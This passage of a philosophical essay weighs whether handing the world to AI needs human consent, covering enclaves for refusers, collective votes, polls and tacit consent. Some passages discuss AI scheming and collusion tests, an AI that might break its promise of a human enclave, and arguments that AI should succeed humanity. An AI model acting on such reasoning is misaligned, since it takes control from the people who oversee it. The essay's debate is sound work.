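The principle comes from Locke, who argues in a passage Dietrich quotes that any number of people may form a political community without asking everybody else, because "it injures not the Freedom of the rest; they are left as they were". Nozick makes a similar point with the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. If a million fans each gladly pay an extra twenty-five cents to watch him play, he ends the season with $250,000 and much more money than anyone else. Nozick asks who could complain of injustice, given that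 everyone was entitled to the quarter they spent. In the decentralised handover, people each give AI systems a small amount of trust, as the fans each give Chamberlain a quarter.

People rarely consent to the combined result of everyone's choices. Families who leave a village for the city never agree together to empty it. Those who stay may lose their school and their bus, but most of us wouldn't say that each departing family had wronged them. If that is right, it is some reason to judge the gradual handover the same way, even though the farmer agreed only to accounting software and never to the state of the world thirty years later. However, the villagers who stay can still vote in national elections and press for a bus.

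The comparison fails for public power. The farmer can entrust her farm to whomever she likes because she owns it, but nobody owns a share of the army or the criminal courts that they could hand to an AI in the same way. As Bentham's Bulldog observes, somebody would eventually have to give AI systems control of the legal system. So the decentralised version can justify a great deal of dependence on AI, and perhaps most of the economic part of a handover, but not the final transfer of public power. Locke's condition also has to hold throughout the handover. Someone who refuses to rely on AI but can no longer open a bank account or see a doctor without dealing with one has not been left as she was, even if nobody intended to force her.

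### Majorities and vetoes

Part of the argument's appeal is that the minority doesn't have to accept the majority's choice. If four billion people vote for AI rule and three billion vote against it, majority voting puts all seven billion under AI rule. With an opt-out, the three billion can live without it, and nobody needs to settle who belonged in the electorate or whether digital minds should have had a vote. The number of people who opt out still matters in one way, because someone who leaves with three billion others will have better schools than someone who leaves with thirty.

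A right to opt out also avoids the veto that a unanimity rule would give to anyone who refuses. If the schoolteacher opts out, she decides how she will live, and everyone else is still free to decide for themselves.

Some refusers, perhaps including the schoolteacher, will want the whole world to stay under human control and have no interest in a human-run patch of it. Dietrich's reply would draw on his example of a socialist who wants to secede and found a socialist republic but can't find anyone to join him. He could emigrate, live among anarchists or join a new vegan republic, but he prefers his present state to any of these. Dietrich thinks that by staying, the socialist tacitly consents to that state. He may not force his fellow citizens into his republic, so he already has every option compatible with their rights. In the same way, a refuser has no right to a world in which nobody lives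 under AI, because it would require the accepters to give up something they want.

The reply is good against somebody who wants to run other people's lives. It is less clearly good against the schoolteacher, because she wants to keep an existing arrangement, while the socialist wants to change one. In her case, the council is asking everybody else to adjust. Whether she coerces the accepters by objecting depends on whether they were entitled to the change.

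Some people will neither accept AI rule nor leave. Dietrich would count them as accepting it, provided that every exit was open and they knew what staying meant. *Revitalizing Consent*, another defence of consent based on exit, argues that if a state wrongly denies people a way out on some matter, they have no duty to obey its laws on that matter. The state may still use force against them where a private person could, for example to prevent a murder. On that view, if the council's offer wrongly closed an exit, people would have no duty to obey the AI systems on that matter, but the systems could still use force to stop crimes like murder.

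### Where the critics break in

Two groups of critics reject step 1, for opposite reasons. Some think everyone should decide the future of the world together, so a handover that leaves the schoolteacher out of the decision wrongs her, even if she can opt out and AI never affects her life. Others think good enough government doesn't need consent, so the council doesn't owe her an opt-out, though it might offer one out of kindness.

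Critics of step 2 doubt that the terms could be fair. Horton finds it bizarre to expect a viable society from people who may have nothing in common except refusing to join another one. He adds that a state that draws up the list of alternatives is already using the authority that consent was meant to establish. Klosko thinks a dissenters' territory has all the drawbacks of telling people to consent or leave, and adds a stigma. Other critics ask who was entitled to the rest of the universe before the council divided it up. Their question is about the baseline, the situation used to judge whether an arrangement has made a refuser worse off.

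Step 3 has drawn the most criticism. David Hume and, more recently, Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, deny that staying counts as consent. Klosko accepts that the patient and the defendant in Beran's examples are bound by their promises. But he points out that the hospital didn't cause the illness and the lawyer didn't bring the charge, whereas a state that tells people to consent or leave has created their predicament. Step 4 is open to Jan Kulveit's objection that nobody alive today has the right to make such a decision for everyone who might come later. A standing offer to those people answers the objection only if the offer still exists when they are born.

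## The case that everyone must decide together

Suppose the council improves its offer until nobody can complain about the terms. The enclave has good schools and hospitals, people can move in and out of it, and children choose again when they grow up. Some critics would still reject the first step of the argument for the opt-out, that a handover is wrong because it imposes AI rule on people who have not agreed to live under it. They say a handover also settles what becomes of a world everyone shares. The schoolteacher asked for a part in that decision, which permission to leave doesn't give her.

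### A say for everyone affected

The most familiar argument for this view rests on the all-affected principle, that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in making it. An old version comes from a rule in Roman law that when a child had several guardians, what touched them all needed the approval of all. Edward I of England quoted the maxim when he summoned churchmen to his parliament of 1295. A handover would affect everybody's laws, work and prospects, so on this principle everybody should help decide whether it happens.

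The principle is harder to defend than it looks, because being affected by a decision is probably not enough to earn a say in it. A person also needs some standing in the matter. Nozick imagines four men who propose marriage to the same woman. Her answer will matter greatly to all four, yet nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. A defender of the opt-out can say the same about the accepters, who are deciding how to live their own lives, however much this upsets the schoolteacher. That would be fair if the accepters put only their own lives under AI. But unlike the suitors, who have no claim to the woman's hand, the schoolteacher already has a small share, as a voter, in running the courts and the army that the council means to give away.

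It is also hard to say whom a decision will affect before it is made, as the political theorist Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007. If the council builds a sealed galaxy for the refusers, it can claim that nothing the AI does elsewhere will affect them. They would then lose their say because of an option the council itself offered. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which would give nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything. That is absurd for a village bus timetable but about right for a handover, at least for living people. Goodin's solution doesn't help much with people not yet born, or with digital minds that will exist only if the handover goes ahead.

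Some theorists prefer a narrower principle, that people should have a say only in the rules they must obey. In the sealed galaxy, the only outside authority over a refuser would be the AI that enforces the ban, so she could claim a say over that AI and little else. Much of the disagreement about opt-outs is about which principle to hold, because the case for the opt-out looks fairly good under this one and much worse if people need a say in whatever affects them.

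Thomas Christiano, one of the theorists Rost surveys, offers a reason for shared decisions that doesn't require measuring effects. He holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. Even a generous enclave could fail this test, because the council's members would be deciding about the world while the schoolteacher decided only where she herself would live.

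### The authority behind the offer

Suppose four siblings inherit a house, and one announces that he is giving it to a housekeeper who will run it better than the family ever did. He says any sibling who objects may keep the garden cottage. However good the cottage is, the others would still ask what made him think the house was his to give. Likewise, anyone who offers refusers an enclave already claims the authority to decide what happens to everything outside it. Horton made a similar complaint about a state that chooses which alternatives its dissenters get, but a state at least governs the territory it is dividing, while the council governs nothing on the scale of the world.

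The comparison is imperfect because the siblings have legal shares in the house, while it is disputed whether human beings jointly own the Earth or the stars. That question needs its own treatment, but the objection needs only the weaker claim that the world doesn't belong to the council.

A defender might answer that the council gives nothing away and only opens AI-run institutions that people are free to join. But then it's unclear why the schoolteacher would have to move. If refusers need an enclave, somebody must be changing the place where they already live. Bentham's Bulldog's compromise avoids this problem by letting refusers stay where they are, but somebody would still be giving AI most of the universe.

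The objection also has less force against offers that claim no authority. In *When fooming, uphold the option to live in an AGI-free world*, kh asks for the galaxy as a minimum from people who are already imposing a handover. Accepting it wouldn't concede that they had a right to impose one, just as a sister can move into the cottage without conceding that her brother had any right to the house.

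Some writers make the same complaint about today's AI companies. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* objects that OpenAI and Anthropic never asked the public whether it wanted their systems. It quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who once planned to let people elect representatives to a new governance board because, in their place, he would want to know why those in charge got to decide what happened to him. If the complaint were only about chatbots, it would apply to most products, since companies rarely ask the public before releasing one. It is stronger against the companies' larger aims. Harvard's Ash Center's *AGI and Democracy* (2024) raises the question of whether pursuing AGI is itself consistent with democratic values.

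A few people in the industry are also open to a full handover. Samuel's *The people who want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium in New York on building an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though their attendance isn't evidence of their employers' policies. When a former congressman disagreed, the organiser, Dan Faggella, told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people were against him, so Faggella evidently doesn't believe the public has agreed.

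### Goods that cannot be shared out

A council could divide land, money and even galaxies between refusers and accepters, but some of what people value can't be divided. The philosopher Charles Taylor calls such goods irreducibly social. A language is a simple example, because nobody can take a personal share of it and still have conversations.

Many social goods survive a split as long as enough people end up on each side. An enclave of three billion could keep its languages, football leagues and religions going. Other goods depend on humanity as a whole. One is a common history, in which people on every continent quarrel with and borrow from each other and know roughly what became of everyone else. Another is that human beings together decide what happens next. If half of humanity goes under AI rule, the other half loses that too. The reader who told kh that private galaxies would destroy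 human unity was worried about goods like these, and kh is partly sympathetic. In a footnote to the essay, kh suggests that people should probably have their lives and values together, with each person contributing to a common whole. That view is hard to reconcile with a galaxy whose residents can never hear from anyone outside it.

Still, the value of a shared good doesn't entitle anybody to keep the others in it. A marriage can't be divided either, yet one partner may end it however much the other treasures it. The schoolteacher can't forbid the accepters to break up a common history merely because she loves it, and they could reply that she spoils a humanity united under wise AI rule by leaving. The fact that the good is indivisible therefore doesn't settle who has to give way, but it does mean that even a refuser with an excellent enclave has lost something the council can't make up for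 with more land. Whichever side leaves also can't set the terms of the separation alone, just as a husband who leaves can't decide by himself who gets the house and where the children live.

### Deciding first, or not at all

People who accept some or all of these arguments disagree about what would satisfy them. One camp would accept an opt-out as long as a collective decision came first. They might compare it to conscientious objection. A parliament that introduces conscription can excuse people whose consciences forbid them to fight, but the exemption is a concession to people who lost the vote, and nobody thinks it authorises the conscription. kh's essay is partly compatible with this view. It treats any choice that leaves little room for anything human as probably catastrophic, but allows that humans might reflect together and conclude that such a future is right.

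The other camp holds that no present generation may give the world away. Jan Kulveit, for example, denies that living people may make extinction-level decisions for everyone who comes later. The idea has a long history. The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius thought that a people could give itself to a king, as a man could sell himself into slavery. Jean-Jacques Rousseau answered in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give himself away, he could not give away his children, who are born free. On this view, the council would have no right to go ahead even if it won a unanimous vote and built a magnificent enclave.

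One reply is that every generation makes irreversible choices for the next one. People who cleared forests and hunted animals to extinction didn't ask their descendants, and people who refuse a handover don't ask them either. If AI rule would end most diseases, people born after a refusal will suffer diseases they could have avoided. The second camp's best answer is that later generations can still choose a handover if this one declines, but they can't undo an irreversible one. That is a good answer unless the alternative to AI rule is a catastrophe such as a war that kills everybody.

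### What the public has been asked

In 2024, Sigal Samuel, a senior reporter at Vox, argued that AI companies lacked the public's permission to build AGI. She rejected the claim that people had already given it by using products such as ChatGPT, which had 100 million active users within two months of its launch. Consent has to be informed, she wrote, and few users know the systems' downsides, such as their energy use. It also has to be free, and people often adopt a technology because they fear falling behind at work. Samuel says she would not be on X, formerly Twitter, if her job as a journalist didn't seem to require it.

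Samuel's best point is that even informed and willing use of one system would not be consent to the larger project. Someone can be happy with software that translates letters or predicts protein shapes without wanting a machine that is better than humans at reasoning in general, so a company can't count its customers as supporters of building one. Samuel wants voters to help answer questions such as whether certain kinds of AI should exist at all, not to write technical rules. She ends with the Roman maxim that what touches all should be approved by all.

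A year later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, turned a similar demand into a petition. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates its launch to 22 October 2025 and lists Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. The Statement doesn't specify which public, how strong the support must be, or whether people could later withdraw it. It doesn't mention opt-outs, and it treats permission as something the public gives collectively.

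The Statement is also limited to building superintelligence and does not cover handing control to it. One of its two conditions is that people can control the AI. An AI that people still control does not have final control of anything, so a government could meet both conditions and still have no mandate for AI rule.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further. The bill they announced on 3 September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently, with no clause that lifts the ban if the public changes its mind, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. It would also pause advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules. A later Congress could still repeal the law.

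Pollsters have asked Americans about several of these ideas. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the most detailed survey, but its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is not a neutral party. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on Bryson Gillette's second poll of voters, a year later. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) used volunteers from online panels and tested several wordings. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports a Data for Progress poll on the new bill.

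| Source | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How companies should develop AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | 64% never, or only once shown to be safe and controllable (30% never); 16% at the normal commercial pace or faster |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, June 2026 | Whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
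| AI Policy Institute | The same voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, late September 2026 | Companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58% oppose; 61% expect humans to keep little or no control |

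Poll results depend heavily on the alternative offered. When the AI Policy Institute set the same temporary ban against no regulation at all, respondents preferred the ban by 63% to 17%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, though that question concerned AI in general. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 46.2% of Americans disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create AI. The polls are therefore much better evidence that most Americans have not approved a race to superintelligence than that they have firmly rejected advanced AI.

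None of these questions mentions an opt-out. The closest to a question about a handover is in Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, where 65% rated the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The figure was 75% among people who knew most about what current AI can do, and 49% among those who knew least. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Both results count against the council, but they cover only Americans, who are about 4% of the world's people.

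### Which body, and by what majority

Bryson Gillette also asked who should determine whether and how anyone develops superhuman AI. The three most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, which are all bodies of appointed experts. Technology companies came fourth. People can want someone other than companies to decide without wanting a world vote, and it's hard to say what body could hold one.

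Samuel points to the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons as cases where countries did act together. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the nuclear weapons treaty. These treaties are also agreements not to do something, which states can make without anybody owning the world. Giving the world away requires somebody with the right to give it.

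The United Nations General Assembly is the closest thing to a world parliament, and Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote there as India. If votes were proportional to population, India and China would cast over a third of them, and the Chinese government doesn't face competitive national elections. A worldwide referendum would let people vote directly, but many of them live under censorship. An assembly chosen by lot might deliberate more carefully than governments or voters in a referendum. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lottery, discussed the climate crisis. Its members could advise governments, but if the schoolteacher's name wasn't drawn, she would have little more reason to obey such an assembly than to obey the council. Rousseau saw the underlying problem when he wrote that a people must already be a people before it can give itself to a king.

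A collective decision would also need a rule for how large the majority must be. Many countries require more than a simple majority to change their constitutions, and amendments to the American one need the approval of three-quarters of the states. A two-thirds vote of humanity would overrule about 2.7 billion people. Even a 95% vote would overrule some 400 million, more than the population of the United States, and a still higher threshold would come close to giving a single person who refuses a veto.

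The hardest problem for this view is explaining why those 400 million should be bound at all. The council's critics say it can't justify imposing AI rule on the schoolteacher by pointing out that she could go elsewhere, but a majority would impose it on her just because she lost the vote. Christiano would answer that a vote, unlike the council's form, gives her as much influence as anyone else. That difference explains why people put up with losing votes on taxes and roads. The argument is less convincing here, because the vote would be on whether to give up voting on the largest questions, and the losers could never reopen it. Most democracies already prevent an ordinary majority from deciding some things, such as whether a minority may vote.

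The first camp can reduce the problem by combining a vote on whether the handover may go ahead with an enclave for those who lose. This is better than either method alone, because the vote answers the complaint about the council's authority, at least for people who accept who gets to vote, and the enclave limits what the winners can do to the losers. The combination still doesn't help someone who voted against breaking up the human world and now has to live in one of the pieces.

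If no existing body has the standing to hold a vote of all humanity, the demand that everyone decide together means, for now, that nobody may hand over the world. Its defenders can accept that, since the lack of a legitimate decision-maker doesn't give whoever acts first the right to decide.

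## The case that consent is not required

Some writers think that handing the world to AI needs no permission if AI would govern well enough, or if AI systems would make better heirs to the world than we do. On their view, an opt-out is a courtesy to people who disagree, or a bargain with them.

Few people in the AI industry publicly argue that consent is not required. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported in November that competitors were attacking a view common inside Anthropic. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* describes that view as a consensus among some employees that humans will, and should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputes this, and its chief executive calls turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea" in a post reprinted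 in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Rivals' claims about what a company's staff privately think are weak evidence, so it is better to look at someone who openly argues for a handover.

### What the AI would have to prove

Bentham's Bulldog wouldn't hand the world to any AI that exists today. People would first need strong evidence that the systems weren't scheming. For example, the systems might behave well even when they could misbehave, or researchers might be able to read their motives from their internal workings. The systems should also have fairly stable preferences, be good at philosophy and be willing to change their values for good reasons. They should prove themselves on something smaller, such as running a company, and then spend a period advising humans on high-stakes decisions. They should take over most decisions only once they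 are immensely more capable than people.

A handover on these terms would be much safer than one that happened through competition between firms. But these terms are all tests of the AI, and none of them requires anybody's agreement. Bentham's Bulldog expects that people might agree to a handover anyway, perhaps because they come to see how often human moral judgement fails.

The requirement about philosophy is probably the hardest to check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI systems are better at it than the best humans, but concedes in a sequel, *Can AI do philosophy?*, that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, so the examiners would have no answer key. As another safeguard, governments could require AI systems from rival companies to agree on a plan before taking power, while investigators check for collusion. This would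 make it harder for one company to control the future, though systems trained on much the same text might make the same mistakes.

### Votes for digital minds

Bentham's Bulldog gives several replies to the charge that a handover would disenfranchise people. One is that if disenfranchisement is wrong, AI systems with better moral judgement than ours would know this and let people run their own affairs. That wouldn't reassure the schoolteacher much, because she would have a say only for as long as the systems thought she should.

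The main reply is that keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than a handover would. Bentham's Bulldog argues that in a world with very many digital minds, the only way to prevent a handover is to disenfranchise them. Suppose there is only one chance in a thousand that digital minds can be sentient, but people eventually create a million of them for every human. The expected number of sentient digital minds is still a thousand per human. Humans might deny all of them a vote and ignore their suffering, as people have often done to those unlike themselves.

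This argument would be strong if such minds already existed. When Britain gave some women the vote in 1918, every man who could already vote lost a little influence, and the men who objected had no claim to a veto or to a territory of their own. But those women already existed, and no party could create millions more of them before the next election.

Wood (2024), in *Our moral obligation toward future sentient AIs?*, complains of a "sleight of hand" in which people imagine sentient AIs and then ask whether it would be unethical to prevent them from existing. He is right to be suspicious, because nobody can deny a vote to a mind that was never created. Bentham's Bulldog can partly avoid the objection, since the reply relies on a forecast that people will create digital minds, not on a duty to create them. But people could choose not to, or to wait. A government could forbid companies to create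 minds with interests of their own until the public had decided whether to share power with them, although it would be hard to tell which systems the ban covered. If the council created nine billion voters and then told the schoolteacher that excluding them would be unjust, it would have caused the problem it was asking her to solve.

The ease of copying software makes matters worse. *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* (Bryson, 2026) opposes legal personhood for any artefact, partly because people can replicate manufactured things quickly. A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought expects powerful people to mass-produce digital minds that vote in their interests. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AI systems under the sway of corporations presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't qualify. The reader replies that a company could build virtuous ones, win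 them the vote and then rewrite their values, because it would still control them. The reader's argument is stronger, at least until somebody finds a way to stop an AI's makers from changing its values.

People could also try to protect digital minds without giving them control. According to *A Sense of Fairness*, an online essay, aligned AIs (AIs that want what people want) would not want the vote, and people shouldn't give it to them. This argument doesn't cover every digital mind, since a copy of a human mind would presumably want a vote as much as the original did. Laws against cruelty are another option, but they protect farm animals badly, so Bentham's Bulldog has reason to doubt that they would be enough.

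### A bargain the AI might reconsider

Bentham's Bulldog next replies with the compromise in which humans keep the Solar System, without conceding that they have a right to refuse AI rule. Humans get the region they care about because so little is lost by letting them have it.

But Bentham's Bulldog also thinks humans may be making a terrible mistake about animals, and all the animals we know of live on Earth. An AI that took the suffering of wild animals seriously would have a reason to interfere in the human region from the first day. It would refrain only if it thought keeping its promise mattered more. Bentham's Bulldog hopes for supremely honourable AI systems, so perhaps it would think so. But the same systems must be willing to change their values in response to new arguments, and one such argument might be that the suffering of trillions of animals matters more than a promise to eight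 billion humans.

### Whether it matters who decides

The third reply is that democratic participation may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions, a view philosophers call instrumentalism. Bentham's Bulldog points out that citizens already elect representatives instead of voting on every law, and that children can't vote. Few people think those who know nothing about cancer must have a say in which treatments researchers develop, yet most voters know little about what they are voting on.

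These examples support the case less than they seem to. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up and get the vote. Researchers may decide which cancer drugs to develop, but a patient can still refuse to take one.

Strict instrumentalism would let anyone govern who could do it well enough. If nine retired judges could run a country better than its parliament, they would be entitled to take over, and the citizens would have no grounds for complaint. Amodei makes much the same objection in the post that NDTV Profit reprints. Advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better or faster decisions, and he thinks the argument against them "applies word for word against governance by AI". He doubts the claim, but says that legitimacy and self-determination should come first even if it were true.

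An instrumentalist can answer that autocracies usually govern badly, because autocrats jail their critics, hear only good news and pass power to their sons. A comment at Forethought suggests that democracies treat their citizens better than dictatorships do, but that the difference may matter less if AI systems run both. The instrumentalist position is consistent, but it implies that the only thing wrong with the nine judges is that they probably wouldn't govern well enough. People who think the judges would be usurpers however well they governed can't rely on instrumentalism to justify a handover.

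The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defended a more careful version in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He held that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better, by their own reasons, by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. He limited this to questions where getting the answer right matters more than deciding for oneself. On his view, an AI might well have authority over drug safety or air traffic. But whether humanity gives up control of its future looks like something we have reason to decide for ourselves. If so, the AI's better judgement would make it a good adviser but not a legitimate authority.

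Another reader of the essay observes that most people already have no real political power and could live freer lives under a benevolent emperor. The schoolteacher's vote has almost certainly never decided a national election. But she and her fellow citizens can remove a government together, and they might never be able to remove the AI.

### How much the stakes excuse

Bentham's Bulldog also argues that even if disenfranchising humans is bad, the stakes outweigh it. Bostrom's rough figure is a quadrillion digital minds for each human. If a handover improved life for only one in a million of them, it would still help a billion minds for every human who lost a say. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to taking away one person's vote to prevent a war that would wipe out a continent.

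Most people would take away the vote in that case, but they wouldn't conclude that the person had no right to it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. The hiker does nothing wrong, but owes the owner for the furniture. If the stakes excuse a handover in the same way, the council owes the refusers something for what it takes from them, and a good enclave might be part of that compensation rather than a courtesy.

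The hiker couldn't wait for better weather, but the council might be able to, since people could still choose a handover later. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't accept that waiting is clearly safer, because humans have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and technology may soon change too fast for human decision-makers. These serious worries support getting AI advice quickly more than they support a permanent transfer. In *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog also wants humanity to reflect before it spreads across the cosmos, and expects that AI could make the reflection fairly short.

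A Forethought podcast with the essayist discusses whether a handover should be reversible or whether we should "tie ourselves to the mast", as Ulysses did to get past the Sirens. Unlike Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him up, the schoolteacher has not asked to be bound.

The argument from numbers could also justify overriding the opt-out. If having a billion minds per human can justify taking the schoolteacher's vote, it can also justify taking her enclave as soon as the AI finds a better use for the land.

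### Worthy successors and children

Others think AI should inherit the world because of what it could become. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Samuel's account of the New York symposium, describes Dan Faggella's keynote. Faggella compared humanity to a torch carrying the flame of consciousness and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame if it could spread it much further. He dismissed the wish to "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes".

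Faggella also interviewed the cosmologist Martin Rees on The Trajectory podcast, in the episode *Martin Rees*, subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". In Faggella's summary, Rees thinks the real tragedy would be squandering the chance of a far more diverse future, not losing our species. The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says in *Can Humanity Survive AI* that human consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

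Even if AI lives could be worth more than ours, it doesn't follow that we must make way for them. A brilliant and kind family has no right to a schoolteacher's flat, even if they would get more out of living there. If AI systems are conscious, they have a claim to decent treatment, and perhaps to a place to live, but people can recognise both claims without handing them the world. The argument that greater worth entitles AI to replace us also makes a human enclave hard to defend, because AI systems could presumably make better use of that territory too.

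Sutton also compares AIs to children. In remarks quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. The comparison is a good reason not to switch off a conscious AI lightly. However, people are allowed to decide not to have a child, and grown children have no right to evict their parents.

Bentham's Bulldog makes better use of a similar comparison. People let future generations take over, even ones whose moral views they expect to disagree with, and most would oppose fixing today's values forever. Nobody decides to hand power to the next generation. The schoolteacher has spent years preparing her pupils to run a country she may not recognise, and they don't need her consent to do it.

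The succession of generations shows that people can lose control of the future without anybody wronging them. But the old lose their power because they die, and no policy could let them keep it, whereas living humans could keep the decisions that a handover would take away. Young people also gain power gradually, while their elders can still vote, and later give way to others in turn, which an AI might never have to do.

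Another difference is that people would design their AI successors. In 2017 Sam Altman wrote that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants", according to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*. Nearly every family and culture helps to shape the next generation, but a few companies could choose the values of an AI that ruled everyone. A slow handover to AI systems that many different communities had shaped would be more like giving way to children. The council's version, with a set date, is much more like handing an office to a candidate nobody else has picked.

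### If it is going to happen anyway

The comparison with children sometimes amounts to an argument that the handover is inevitable. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes Sutton's view that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that we should not resist it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that in the long run AI systems will be so much more capable than humans that competition will favour whoever lets them make the critical decisions. On this view, people can choose only the kind of handover.

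An event can be inevitable without being legitimate. Luxembourg had no chance of stopping the German army in 1940, but that gave Germany no right to govern it. Inevitability can, however, change what it makes sense to demand. If nobody could prevent a handover, the schoolteacher would do better to press for a good enclave than to insist that the handover not happen.

There is also good reason to doubt that a handover is inevitable any time soon. Bentham's Bulldog says only that lasting human control is likely infeasible without very strong coordination from the top. The same essay recommends an international AI project and restrictions on building AI as tight as those on nuclear bombs. A world that could enforce those rules could probably also delay a handover for a long time.

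The people building AI may feel more helpless than they are. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi quotes the writer Ruxandra Teslo, who describes a feeling of inevitability among them and says some want an external force to stop them because they can't stop on their own. That sounds like a coordination problem between competitors, which governments sometimes solve. The only plan Zvi knows of that avoids a handover and isn't at least as bad is not to build superintelligent AI. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* similarly demands that a legitimate democratic process begin by deciding whether to build such AI at all. If Zvi is right, a council that builds superintelligence and then calls the handover inevitable has itself removed the alternative.

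### Why offer a way out at all

People who think consent is unnecessary still have reasons to offer an opt-out. The simplest is that some refusers would be miserable under AI rule no matter how good it was, and an enclave would spare them that with little burden on anyone else. An instrumentalist should care about this because the refusers' lives are among the results that count.

A right to opt out could also prevent a war. Millions of people might sabotage data centres or take up arms if they thought a handover would leave them nowhere to live as they wished, and some governments might join them. A credible enclave would give them less reason to fight. But if enclaves were granted to prevent war, what refusers got would depend on how much trouble they could cause. A nuclear-armed state that rejected AI rule might get a continent, while the schoolteacher, who poses no military threat, might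 get very little.

The offer might also improve the decision by freeing people from the fear that *Sanctuary for Humans* describes. After the decision, an enclave could help if its residents stayed in contact with everyone else. We have no list of correct moral answers to check an AI's philosophy against, but a community outside the AI's influence might notice if the accepters had started to approve of something monstrous. Refusers in a galaxy sealed off from everyone else could not do this, and refusers anywhere would need some way to get the AI to take their warnings into account.

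## Whether accepting or staying silent counts as agreeing

Suppose the council's deadline has passed and 97% of adults live in the AI-run world. Some signed the form to accept, but most never returned it. The council announces that humanity has agreed to the handover. That could mean that each person agreed to live under AI rule, or that they agreed the handover should happen. The case for the opt-out needs only the first kind of agreement, but people who hear a figure like 97% will naturally take it as approval of the whole project.

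### The sleeper on the ship

Hume made the classic case against treating staying as agreement in *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He was answering the view that anyone who lives under a prince they could leave has tacitly promised to obey him. Hume asks whether a poor peasant is really free to leave his country when he knows no foreign language or customs and lives from day to day on small wages. He writes that we might as well claim a man freely accepts a ship captain's rule by staying aboard, though others carried him on while he slept and he would drown if he left.

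The council could help the peasant by paying his fare, giving him land and making sure that people in the enclave speak his language. The sleeper is harder to help. A lifeboat would give him a way off the ship, but whether or not he took it, he could still ask who had carried him on board.

Hume also thinks that people can consent only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. Most people, he says, think they owe allegiance by birth, so it would be absurd to treat their staying as a decision. A farmer who thinks the council's form is census paperwork and the AI systems are the new government is in the same position. Hume thinks the nearest thing to real tacit consent is when a foreigner settles in a country already knowing its ruler and laws. Nobody who accepts on the date of the handover could be like this foreigner, because nobody would yet have seen AI govern. Someone who grew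 up in the enclave, visited the AI-run world and moved there at thirty would be a much better example.

His last case is a usurper who rules for ten or twelve years with garrisons so well disciplined that nobody even murmurs. When the old prince returns, the people welcome him. Yet they had lived just as quietly under the usurper, so if staying put is consent, they consented to both. The case is also a problem for *Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022), which defends tacit consent but defines it as the absence of active dissent rather than as residence. This definition handles the schoolteacher better, because she could stay at home and still count as a dissenter if she protested. But the usurper's subjects didn't protest either, so silence is evidence of consent only where it is safe to speak.

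Hume calls consent the best foundation a government can have, but he thinks it is very rare and that people ought to obey even without it, because society couldn't survive otherwise. The council could make the same argument for AI rule, but it would then have to show that society needs AI rule, and the number of people who stayed would no longer matter.

### Simmons's test for silence

Simmons agrees with Hume that most citizens have never consented to their governments, but he thinks silence can sometimes count as consent. In his example, Chairman Jones tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, so the members have all consented and now have a duty to come on Tuesday. Simmons holds that any consent must be intentional and voluntary, and he gives five conditions under which silence can express it.

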